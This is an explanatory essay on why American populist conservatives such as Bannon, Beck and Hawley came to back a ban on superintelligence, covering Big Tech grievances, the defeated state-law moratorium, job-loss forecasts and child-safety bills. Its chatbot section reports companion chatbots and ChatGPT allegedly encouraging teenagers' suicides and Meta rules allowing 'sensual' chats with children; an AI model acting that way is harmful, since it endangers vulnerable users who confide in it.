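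Stokes thought the populists had deeper aims than their usual complaints suggested. Bannon would readily tell reporters that data centres were draining the country's water, but Stokes put their share at about 0.2 percent of national freshwater consumption and called the issue essentially fake. He suggested that the populists used such complaints mainly to weaken the billionaires' power, and later in the article that their real aims were spiritual. The two readings are compatible, and Bannon's own words support both. Stokes opposes the populists in this argument and has a business that depends on AI.

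By September 2026 Bannon sounded more moderate about American AI. He told NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) that the technology had "some real upsides". He wanted regulation, and a slowdown to give the government time to write it. He did not want to halt American development, though he would shut down China's. He also distrusted the AI companies that were by then asking for rules, because regulation could protect the largest of them from competition. These views don't strictly contradict his signature, since the statement would leave most AI development alone, but he was now describing a regulator, possibly something like the old Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the prohibition he had signed in October 2025.

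### Did either man change his mind?

Beck's language hardened within about four months. In the early summer he told Harris that he wanted to slow down "some", and in October he told Tegmark that it had to stop. The release of Grok 4, which he had called a crossroads, may have contributed, but he did not mention it to Tegmark. His view may also have changed less than his language, because he was discussing state laws for AI in general with Harris and superintelligence with Tegmark. His distinction between tools and masters roughly supports light limits on AI in general and a ban on superintelligence. He had feared AI for years, and he could support the statement's simple demand without settling the argument over state and federal power.

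Bannon's opposition to AI predated the statement. He had a transhumanism editor, had written the foreword to a book against transhumanism, and was saying that AI "must be stopped" four months before the October 2025 launch. The statement also suited him better than the 2023 pause letter, whose signers wanted six months to make AI safer before continuing. That offered little to someone who objects to the goal itself. The statement would still allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed, but Bannon considers the project blasphemous and would presumably refuse even then.

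Yet Bannon held much of this view in March 2023, and there is no evidence that he signed the pause letter. By 2025 his political situation had changed more than his opinion of AI. In 2023 AI executives were mostly outside his movement. Two years later some of the industry's most powerful figures had allied with Trump, and Bannon was competing with them for influence. His complaint about a new aristocracy for MAGA would have made little sense in March 2023.

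## How did distrust of Big Tech turn against the AI companies?

Conservatives were angry at technology companies before ChatGPT, mostly over speech on social media. They objected to the content platforms removed and the accounts they closed, and questioned the platforms' right to do either. In 2025 that anger spread to the AI companies, chiefly through a fight over whether states could regulate them. Before Bannon signed the statement, he had helped defeat the industry once in Congress.

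### The older grievance

Social media companies moderate content by removing or hiding posts that break their rules. During 2020 they tightened those rules to deal with false claims about covid and the presidential election, and many conservatives thought the companies were targeting them. That October, less than three weeks before the election, Twitter stopped users from sharing a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited the story's spread. Twitter's chief executive soon admitted that blocking the links had been wrong, but few on the right forgave him.

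Bannon had his own grievance. In November 2020 Twitter permanently suspended the account of his programme, *War Room*, after he said on air that he would like to put the heads of two senior officials on pikes. After Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, YouTube deleted the programme's channel. Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump, who was still president, and Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. The companies said they were trying to prevent violence. Many conservatives concluded that a few executives could silence anyone they chose.

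Those executives were hard to hold to account. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the platforms remove in good faith. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to restrict account bans, but the industry delayed both with lawsuits.

Yet by October 2025 the platforms had conceded a lot to conservatives. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and let Trump back on. Meta, Facebook's owner, dropped its American fact-checkers in January 2025. That year Meta, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) paid roughly $60 million in total to settle Trump's lawsuits over their bans on him. If censorship on social media had been the main reason to prohibit superintelligence, the case for prohibition should have looked weaker to conservatives in 2025 than in 2023.

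A newer version of the complaint was that chatbots were politically biased. Musk and Denton had raised it by the spring of 2023, and critics got a vivid example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google apologised and temporarily stopped Gemini from drawing people.

Trump's White House later took up this complaint. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that Trump issued an order against "woke" AI in the federal government in 2025, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) describes the guidance that followed in December. Before an agency buys an AI system, it must determine whether the system meets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A company that fails could lose federal contracts, but it can still build whatever it likes. A conservative whose main worry was woke chatbots therefore had the administration's support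 and no obvious need for a prohibition.

### The tech right in Trump's second administration

The guests at Trump's inauguration in January 2025 included Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had suspended Trump's accounts four years earlier, and Jeff Bezos, whose company had cut off Parler. Bannon called such men "oligarchs". Three days before the ceremony, Inskeep asked him whether they were buying influence (*Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, 2025). Bannon said they were trophies who were there because Trump's movement had broken them. But he also accused them of "techno-feudalism" and said they did not believe in the basic principles of self-government.

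The claim that the billionaires are broken men is hard to reconcile with the claim that they threaten self-government. When Inskeep asked Bannon what he would do if the billionaires got what they wanted from Trump, Bannon answered only that his movement was battle hardened.

The two camps split over immigration that winter. H-1B visas let American employers hire skilled foreign workers, and technology companies rely on them heavily. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that before Trump took office, the far-right activist Laura Loomer was already attacking the appointment of Sriram Krishnan, the AI adviser who later dismissed the statement. Musk defended the visas and posted that he would "go to war" over them. Bannon said they were unfair to workers born in the United States.

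Trump sided with Musk. Confino (2025), in *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk’s political influence*, points out that this reversed Trump's first-term policy of limiting the visas. Musk had also spent about $277 million to help re-elect him. Bannon told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he had been willing to put up with Musk because of the money, but no longer was. "I will have Elon Musk run out of here by Inauguration Day," he said, in the translation that Axios' *Bannon vows to have Musk "run out" of the White House* (2025) quotes. He added that Musk would not have full access to the White House and would be "like any other person".

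Bannon missed his deadline for forcing Musk out by months. Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project, and Bannon was still attacking him in March, when cabinet members challenged Musk's authority over their departments. Pager and Haberman (2025) report in *Bannon, Musk tiff will 'affect everybody'* that Bannon suggested on *War Room* that Musk was starting to weigh Trump down. Musk left the government at the end of May. Tina Nguyen of The Verge credits his departure to populists inside the White House, who had persuaded Trump that Musk's people were disloyal. Musk had also fallen out with Trump over the budget.

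The January quarrel was about visas, not AI, which does not come up in Confino's article or in NPR's published conversation. Bannon even praised Musk to Inskeep for his support in the 2024 campaign, his plan to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and the money and social media platform he brought to politics in Europe. But the populists learned from the dispute that Trump might choose the technology executives over them, and that lesson lasted. Woolf found that the $100,000 fee Trump imposed on the visas in September 2025 did not placate important voices in the movement.

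### The block on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025 the two camps began a larger quarrel, this time about AI. They disagreed over preemption, the use of federal power to override state laws. In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium on state AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with fifty different sets of rules. A House committee then put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill.

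The House passed the bill before most opponents had noticed the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and one of Trump's loudest supporters at the time, admitted in June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She said she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium.

Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern taxes or spending. Cruz therefore linked the moratorium to federal money, so a state that regulated AI would lose its share of a new $500 million fund. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired because opponents warned that the wording put the country's entire $42 billion broadband programme at risk. Bannon said the measure would force Republican states to choose between protecting people from AI and giving them rural internet.

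Many on the right opposed the provision blocking state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress that they supported "American AI dominance" but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson and the Heritage Foundation also opposed it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Most of these opponents wanted to defend the states' right to make laws, not to stop AI.

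Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs an advocacy group called the Article III Project, made the complaint about technology companies central to his case against the moratorium. On *War Room* he called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Even Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium, said in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had made the difference in its defeat.

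### The vote of 1 July 2025

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the provision's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that the moratorium would last five years instead of ten and would spare laws that protected children or stopped AI from copying musicians' voices. Critics pointed out that states still could not enforce those laws if the laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

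The deal lasted about a day. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday, 30 June, and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, but Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original, and they spent the day urging viewers to call their senators. Davis claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon phoned Blackburn and offered his audience's support, while Davis pressed Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed deleting the whole provision.

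The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI moratorium from the budget reconciliation bill after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* both record the count. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

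The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was. On Monday morning the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to survive, and even after Blackburn changed sides, Nguyen counted the Senate as split 50–50. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then gave the opponents a majority. Trump had privately called the compromise "terrific", according to Cruz, but he said nothing in public. Once the moratorium was going to lose, Republicans had little to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to delete it.

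It is also uncertain how much of this was Bannon's doing. Republican aides and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit. Jason Van Beek, who handles government affairs for FLI, said events had gone "basically" as the two men described them. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had talked her out of the compromise. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a legal analysis by LawAI, a research institute, which found that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders that Monday. Bannon and Davis probably made it much harder for her to stay in the deal, but she also had a good reason to leave that had nothing to do with them.

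On 26 August, Woolf reports, an industry group that included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman responded by pledging $200 million to two political committees that would oppose sceptics of AI in the 2026 elections. Bannon and Beck signed the statement eight weeks later. Neither is known to have linked his signature to the committees or to the vote, but by then anyone who already thought the companies wanted to buy their way out of regulation had fresh evidence.

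### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to try again to override state AI laws. David Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put the measure into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sanders and Greene objected once more, as did Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who in 2021 had signed a state law limiting social media companies' power to ban users. The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, reported that more than 200 state legislators had sent a letter of protest. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

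A draft White House executive order against state AI laws leaked in November, and *War Room* began a new campaign when rumours spread that Trump was about to sign such an order. In *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, Nguyen quotes Joe Allen's warning that Trump would enrage everyone who had trusted him to defend "legacy Americans", a far-right term for people with deep family roots in the country. Allen connected the dispute over AI to the earlier one over visas by saying that technology companies were probably a greater threat to legacy Americans' jobs and rights than immigrants were.

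Populists also sent the White House two drafts of their own, without success. Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It gives the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and it makes states with such laws ineligible for part of their remaining broadband money. Sacks and another Trump adviser must also draft a federal law to override conflicting state rules. That draft may not override state laws on child safety, but the order puts no such limit on the lawsuits.

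Bannon blamed Sacks, writing in a text message to Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and "now completely misleads the President on preemption" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). Inquisitr reported that on the social network GETTR, Bannon called the executive order "entirely unenforceable" and accused the "tech bros" of turning Trump's base against him while they enriched themselves. In both messages, Bannon presented Trump as the victim of bad advice.

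He was partly right about the law, since a president cannot repeal a state law by signing an order. The law firm Goodwin (2025) questioned whether the administration could do by executive action what it had failed to do in Congress, and DWT was certain that states would challenge any concrete steps. But "entirely" goes too far, because the government can sue states and attach some conditions to grants, and the threat of either might discourage a state from passing a law.

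The defence bill and the order came after the statement's launch, so they cannot explain why anyone signed in October. They do show that the populists' quarrel with the industry was still growing afterwards.

### From distrust to prohibition

Neither Bannon nor Beck has set out a full argument that leads from distrust of the companies to a ban on superintelligence. Remarks by several people on the right supply most of it:

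1. Technology companies used their power over speech against conservatives, and nobody held them to account.
2. AI will give a few companies far more power than social media did.
3. The companies are trying to escape accountability again, this time with the president's help.
4. So they must not be allowed to build the most powerful form of AI.

The Associated Press found that conservatives who thought social media firms had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections wanted technology companies held accountable for something as risky as AI. Davis told Nguyen that the "AI oligarchs hate us" and wanted, among other things, to "cancel conservatives". That summer, Beck said on air with Tristan Harris that social media had looked like a great thing and was now "destroying us", yet was like a radio from 1928 compared with AI. He was thinking more of harm to children than of censorship,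 but both arguments hold that companies that handled social media badly should not be trusted with a more powerful technology.

The people Bannon blames have changed. After the July vote, he told Nguyen that he opposed AI "driven by four people", and named Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei and Sacks. He later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of the five ran a social network in January 2021. Musk later bought Twitter and lifted its ban on Trump, and Amodei had argued publicly against the moratorium that Bannon was fighting. Hassabis works for Google, which owns YouTube, but he runs its AI laboratory. Bannon's hostility seems to be directed at a class of people and their ambitions, and his old complaint about censorship accounts for only part of it.

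A larger difficulty is that distrust of the companies does not explain support for a ban. In the summer of 2025, nearly everyone on the right who argued from that distrust asked only for regulation. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the moratorium, said that everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China and that they disagreed only about how. Bannon said in July, "I'm not against AI," and objected to AI that was "completely unregulated". So the moderate tone he took with NPR in 2026 was not new. Distrust of the companies had led him to ask for rules, so something else must have led him to support a ban.

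### Competition, open models and liability

Someone who distrusts the AI companies could just as well call for more competition as for a ban on superintelligence. Davis's word "monopolists" suggests antitrust action, such as breaking up dominant firms or stopping them from buying their rivals. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, was also chief marketing officer of the start-up Uncensored AI, and he supported the moratorium. He wanted "one set of rules, not 50" and feared that Democratic states would hand the future to China. A rival chatbot addresses a conservative's complaint about biased chatbots more directly than a ban on superintelligence does.

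Open models go further, because when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. No executive can cut off a user or impose his politics on everybody, which would address the grievance of 2021 almost exactly. Liability, which Harris recommended to Beck, would address the complaint about accountability by letting people harmed by AI sue.

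These remedies work for AI that people can control. More competitors would not help if any one of them could build something that escaped control, and they might speed up the race. Nobody can recall open weights after publication, and no court could compensate people for human extinction. Distrust is therefore a much stronger reason for prohibition when combined with Beck's belief that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence, or Bannon's that the project is wicked in itself. Without one of those beliefs, competition and liability seem more proportionate.

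Conservatives have also long objected that regulation protects the largest firms, since they can afford lawyers and small rivals can't. Trump made a version of this argument in his order, saying that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, and Bannon had the same worry by 2026. But the largest firms did not act in 2025 as if state rules would help them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for major companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly points out that much of the industry fought hard against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review on only the largest developers.

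This evidence doesn't fully answer the objection, because big companies may dislike state rules and still welcome a single federal one that they help to write. But Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047, had reason to doubt that they want a federal rule either. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he recalls that during an earlier fight over internet rules, telecoms companies insisted that the federal government should handle the matter while making it impossible for Congress to act.

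A flat prohibition is harder for the largest firms to capture than a licensing system, because there is no licence to win. It would still leave those firms dominant in every kind of AI short of superintelligence. Enforcing it would also take a strong government, which is awkward for conservatives who believe that officials and platforms worked together to censor them. Lifting the ban would require a consensus of scientists, many of whom work for the companies that Bannon and Davis distrust.

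## How do fears for jobs and children support a ban?

Conservatives who distrusted the AI companies mostly asked for rules. Many also worried, more concretely, that AI would take people's jobs and that chatbots were hurting children. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has made the fullest case on both, though he is not known to have signed the statement. Bannon and Beck, who did sign, had similar worries. These worries do not easily support a prohibition, because most of the harm comes from AI that companies already sell, which the statement would leave on the market.

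### Bannon and the forecast of mass unemployment

Populist warnings about jobs rely heavily on one forecast. In late May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported his forecast, also quoted Bannon predicting that AI would devastate administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30, and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

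Bannon repeated the warning on *War Room* the same day, saying the country had to get ahead of the problem or face "mass unemployment". He also granted that AI "may have tremendous upside for man", according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), but said its dark side was unlimited and that people had to review it and think it through. He was already worried about AI spinning out of control, but five months before he signed the statement he was asking for a review rather than a ban.

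Charlie Kirk, the founder of Turning Point USA, expected the same upheaval but took some satisfaction in it. He wrote on X that AI would probably spare manual workers, and that it would first hurt white-collar workers, who had been voting for Democrats in growing numbers. A populist who agreed with Kirk had less reason to stop AI, since his opponents would suffer first.

Amodei is an awkward source for Bannon to cite, because only weeks later Bannon counted him among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". Jon Stokes, the technology writer who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media, pointed out that Amodei also had a financial reason to make such claims. A company that might replace most human labour can tell investors that its potential market is the world's entire wage bill. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Amodei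 was changing what he said about jobs. His original forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to say it failed.

### Hawley's case for work

Hawley used Amodei's forecast, without naming him, in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025, seven weeks before the statement's launch. He went well beyond office jobs, saying that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", along with taxi and delivery drivers, and that robots would then reach factories, banks and fast-food restaurants. Kirk had expected AI to spare many of these workers. "Near instantly" is also hard to believe, because haulage firms would have to replace their trucks and states would have to allow the new ones on the road.

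Hawley's first proposal was to guarantee every American the right to pursue a vocation, meaning work by which a man can provide for himself and his family. He wanted the law to reserve most jobs for people. He said only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment. He also wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, and the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems. He mentioned superintelligence once, as one of the things Silicon Valley was racing towards, and did not propose to prohibit it. Another speaker at the conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, did warn about superintelligence itself. In some ways Hawley asked for more than the statement's signers did. Taken literally, his rule about driving would ban driverless taxis, which the statement would not affect.

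Two weeks after the statement's launch, Hawley turned the reporting proposal into a bill with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to Warner's office in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The department would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reported that both senators cited Amodei's forecast as a reason for the bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026, according to Congressman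 Steven Horsford's office in *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

A bill to count layoffs is a much weaker measure than a prohibition. Warner said the bill would "finally" give a clear picture of AI's effect on the workforce, implicitly admitting that Congress did not yet have one.

Hawley also sought support from labour unions, which is unusual for a Republican. In June 2026 he attacked the AI companies at the convention of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, and told its members that "mega corporations" had lost their moral compass. Axios obtained the speech (*Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*, 2026).

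Hawley sees lost wages as only part of the damage. He told the conference that a man without work cannot support a wife or children, provide for his future or enjoy any independence, and so "is not free". In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, a June 2026 article for The Free Press, Hawley (2026) used the Puritans' word "calling" for labour that builds a community, supports a family and gives a person an earned place in society. He wrote that when Bill Gates predicts AI will leave people unneeded for most things, Gates is describing a crisis of meaning.

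This is why he rejects universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work, which some technology executives have proposed as a remedy for automation. "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem," he wrote, and he thought the payment would make it worse.

The conservative case also holds that mass unemployment would make families dependent on government, though Hawley implies this more than he states it. If most households could not earn a living, a government payment, funded by taxes on the few companies that owned the machines, would most likely replace their wages. Officials could cut the payment or attach conditions to it, and a family with no wage to fall back on would have to comply. Conservatives have long made this argument about welfare, but mass unemployment would extend it from the poor to nearly everyone. Amodei made a similar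 point to Axios, saying that democracy depends on average people having leverage because they create economic value, and that without that leverage "things become kind of scary".

If Hawley is right about work, AI could be safe and still do great damage. An obedient superintelligence that did every job well and paid for everyone's upkeep would meet the statement's first condition, that scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but Hawley would presumably still object. His argument fits the second condition, public consent, better because voters who wanted to keep their jobs could refuse it.

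### Hall's objection

Some on the right think fears of job losses help the left. Wynton Hall directs social media for Breitbart News, the right-wing site Bannon once ran, and wrote *Code Red*, a 2026 book on the politics of AI. He argues that advocates of basic income and redistribution are using these fears to promote those policies.

Hall can point to real proposals. In the interview that alarmed Bannon, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3 percent of an AI company's revenue from its models to the government for redistribution. He also said the solutions would involve taxes on people like him. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, warned in a late 2025 report that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs within a decade. According to ESG Dive, he proposed a "robot tax" on companies that automate heavily and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.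 In September 2026 Bannon shared a stage with Sanders to talk about AI, though NPR noted that they disagreed about what to do.

But Hall's point about how people use the forecast doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Sanders could be exploiting a real danger. Not everyone who raises the alarm wants redistribution, either. Hawley repeats Amodei's numbers but rejects basic income outright. A conservative who believes the forecast and shares Hall's dislike of redistribution might even find a ban attractive, because people who keep their jobs don't need payments to replace their wages.

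### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an August 2025 study of payroll records covering millions of American workers, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They compared jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with jobs where it can't. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The Washington Examiner's *Concerns abound that Trump's AI push will magnify labor market woes* reported the finding alongside Hawley's speech, but described the 13 percent as a fall in entry-level employment, without mentioning that it was relative to less exposed jobs.

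The study supports Bannon's concern about people under 30, but overall employment was still growing, so it does not show AI putting large numbers of Americans out of work.

Other economists have found even smaller effects. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale used the government's monthly household survey to measure how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. It found no discernible disruption, with the mix changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours, and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to either. All three studies predate the more capable systems of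 2026, so they are weaker evidence about the present than about the first years after ChatGPT.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their numbers could fall noticeably without much effect on national figures. How much of the fall AI caused is less clear. Technology companies hired too many people while interest rates were near zero, then cut back when rates rose in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford economists tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firms. Stokes blames overhiring and similar causes for most of the technology layoffs attributed to AI. But he also wrote that his own start-up no longer hires junior programmers because AI tools do their work, and layoff counts don't include such decisions.

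Forecasters also disagree. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that wider use of AI could affect up to 2.5 percent of total employment, the Examiner reported, far below Amodei's range for unemployment. The employment studies support concern about young people starting office careers, but they show nothing like the collapse Hawley described, and the truckers he mentioned were not in the group that had lost ground.

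### Companion chatbots and children

Evidence of harm to children consists mainly of individual cases. A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character in an ongoing relationship with the user. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations on the app Character.AI with a companion chatbot he had named after a *Game of Thrones* character. WLRN (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that the chatbot had encouraged him to "come home".

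Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and over several months came to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so the danger extended beyond companion products such as Character.AI.

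In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. Hawley announced a Senate investigation of the company. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* connects the investigation with his speech attacking Silicon Valley at the National Conservatism Conference a few weeks later. In that speech he called protecting children "our lodestar" and proposed checking the ages of chatbot users.

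On 16 September Hawley held a hearing of the Senate subcommittee he chairs, where Raine's father, Setzer's mother and another parent testified. The parents' accounts gave senators a reason to act, although they cannot show how often chatbots harm young users, and suicide rarely has a single cause. By mid-October Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025).

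Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six days after the statement's launch, with bereaved parents present. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and make it a crime for companies to offer minors AI that solicits or produces sexual content (Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. The approved version also has criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots urge minors to harm themselves or commit violence (Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

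Opponents objected mainly to the bill's breadth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the bill's definitions could cover nearly any system that gives human-like answers, including search summaries and customer service tools (EFF). Users would have to prove their age with identity documents, biometric data or financial data, and companies could face fines of up to $100,000 per violation. Civil liberties groups said firms would respond by shutting minors out of even basic tools, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*.

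*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that the bill takes the decision away from parents. It was published by ITIF, an industry-funded think tank that had also criticised the pause letter. The second objection should trouble conservatives, who usually want parents rather than Washington to make such choices. Hawley answers that society already forbids children to drive or drink.

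The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote in late June, a delay Hawley blamed on pressure from technology companies. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in November senators still hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass online safety measures. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that in October Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked Google what it knew about children becoming dependent on AI for schoolwork and emotional support.

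Glenn Beck also worries about AI companions for adults. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in an interview that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants more, and that AI could help fill the gap. Beck replied on air that social media had caused much of this loneliness, and that Zuckerberg, who built Facebook, was now offering to cure it. He and his co-host cited a study in which people aged 15 to 24 spent 35 percent less time socialising than people that age had two decades earlier, and Beck sarcastically wondered why "our kids are killing themselves". He said AI must never be anyone's friend, because a company that supplied people's friends would have enormous power to manipulate them.

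### Florida's partnership with the Future of Life Institute

In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida appeared with Setzer's mother and said that, without a proper response, AI could bring "an age of darkness and deceit". He backed a state AI Bill of Rights that included restrictions on companion chatbots. The bill failed in the legislature's 2026 regular session, and News From The States' *Florida's AI Bill of Rights* expressed doubt that his attempt to revive it would succeed. Trump's administration had contacted the speaker of the Florida House to discourage the bill.

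FLI co-founders Max Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher, joined the campaign that March, appearing beside DeSantis at an event in Florida. Tegmark repeated the comparison with restaurant inspections that he had made on Beck's programme, and Chita-Tegmark warned of chatbots that engage children in sexualised and violent conversations (WLRN (2026)).

Three days later, on 9 March, FLI announced a formal partnership with the state. Hardin (2026), in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*, described two projects. One was a course teaching crisis counsellors to recognise when AI had contributed to a person's distress or dependency. The other was an online form where parents, teachers or anyone else could report harm from an AI product to the state, which would use the reports to inform new laws. FLI called the partnership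 the first of its kind between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation.

FLI did not mention superintelligence when it described the two projects. A counsellor could take the course, and a parent could fill in the form, without an opinion on the statement.

### From present harms to a future ban

If governments had adopted the statement's ban in 2023, Character.AI and OpenAI could still have offered the chatbots that Setzer and Raine used, because neither chatbot was close to being a superintelligence. Employers could also still have replaced junior programmers with AI. Anyone who cites these harms in support of the ban therefore needs a further argument for how they relate to superintelligence. Speakers on the right and speakers at FLI have offered different arguments.

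| Speaker | Harm stressed | Connection with more powerful AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bannon | Lost entry-level jobs | Job losses will grow and the technology may escape control | A review in May 2025, the ban in October |
| Hawley | Lost jobs; chatbots that harm children | The companies have behaved recklessly; job losses will spread across the economy | Liability, inspection, reserved jobs and limits for minors |
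| Beck | AI friends | Meta's record shows what it would do with more influence | Refusing AI friends; he backed the ban mainly from fear of losing control |
| DeSantis | Chatbots that harm children | The harm will get worse the longer governments wait | State laws and the partnership with FLI |
| Tegmark | Chatbots that harm children | AI companies escape the safety checks other industries face | Safety rules now, and the ban |

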